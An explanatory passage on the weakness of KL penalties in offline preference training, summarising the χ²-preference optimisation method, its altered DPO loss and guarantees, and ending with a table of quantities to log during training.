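The KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a few responses have become far more probable. Suppose 1% of a policy's output consists of responses that are 10,000 times as probable as under the reference model. They add only 0.01 × log 10,000 ≈ 0.09 to the KL divergence.

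*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes the KL penalty too weak for offline training. The paper measures coverage by averaging π/π_ref, rather than its logarithm, over the policy's own responses. The same 1% adds 100 to this average. Data sampled from the reference contain hardly any of those responses, so a single lucky win can make a bad response look good.

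Their method, χ²-preference optimisation, penalises the χ² divergence, which grows with the ratio itself, together with the KL divergence. Writing z for π/π_ref, the only change to the DPO loss is to replace log z with z + log z:

loss = −log σ(β · [(z_chosen + log z_chosen) − (z_rejected + log z_rejected)])

If the rejected response keeps its reference probability and the expression in square brackets has to reach 5, DPO requires the chosen response to become 148 times as probable, while the new loss requires it to become only 4.5 times as probable.

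Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data the method needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it is compared with. For methods without such protection, the amount depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. They also prove that adding a supervised term to DPO does not give the same guarantee for realistic language models. The main proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model and pairs sampled from the reference. They show that a guarantee this strong is impossible for general preferences, the setting IPO was designed for.

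The new loss does not directly stop the probabilities of both responses from falling, because z + log z is almost the same as log z when z is far below 1. For example, log-ratios of −10 and −15 still give a difference of 5, as in DPO. The language-model experiments cover only Reddit summaries, so a developer who tries the method should keep logging the same quantities as for the other losses.

### What to log

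| What to log | Warning sign | Does changing β help? |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, separately | Both fall while the margin grows | A higher β can limit the fall but not reverse it; remove very similar pairs or rebalance the gradients |
| Entropy and total probability of the ten likeliest tokens, on held-out chosen responses | Entropy turns downwards while the chosen likelihood falls, or the total shrinks | A higher β may delay it; stopping earlier also helps |
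| Ranking accuracy, next to reward accuracy | Most margins are positive, but many pairs stay in the wrong order | A lower β can correct more pairs, but check that the samples do not get worse |
| KL divergence on the policy's own samples | It climbs while the dataset margins barely change | A higher β usually helps; new pairs from the current policy address the cause |
| The largest log-ratios among those samples | A few responses are thousands of times as probable as before | Only partly; read these responses and consider a χ² penalty |
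| Answer quality and refusal rate on held-out prompts | They get worse while the loss improves | It depends on which of the other signs appears |
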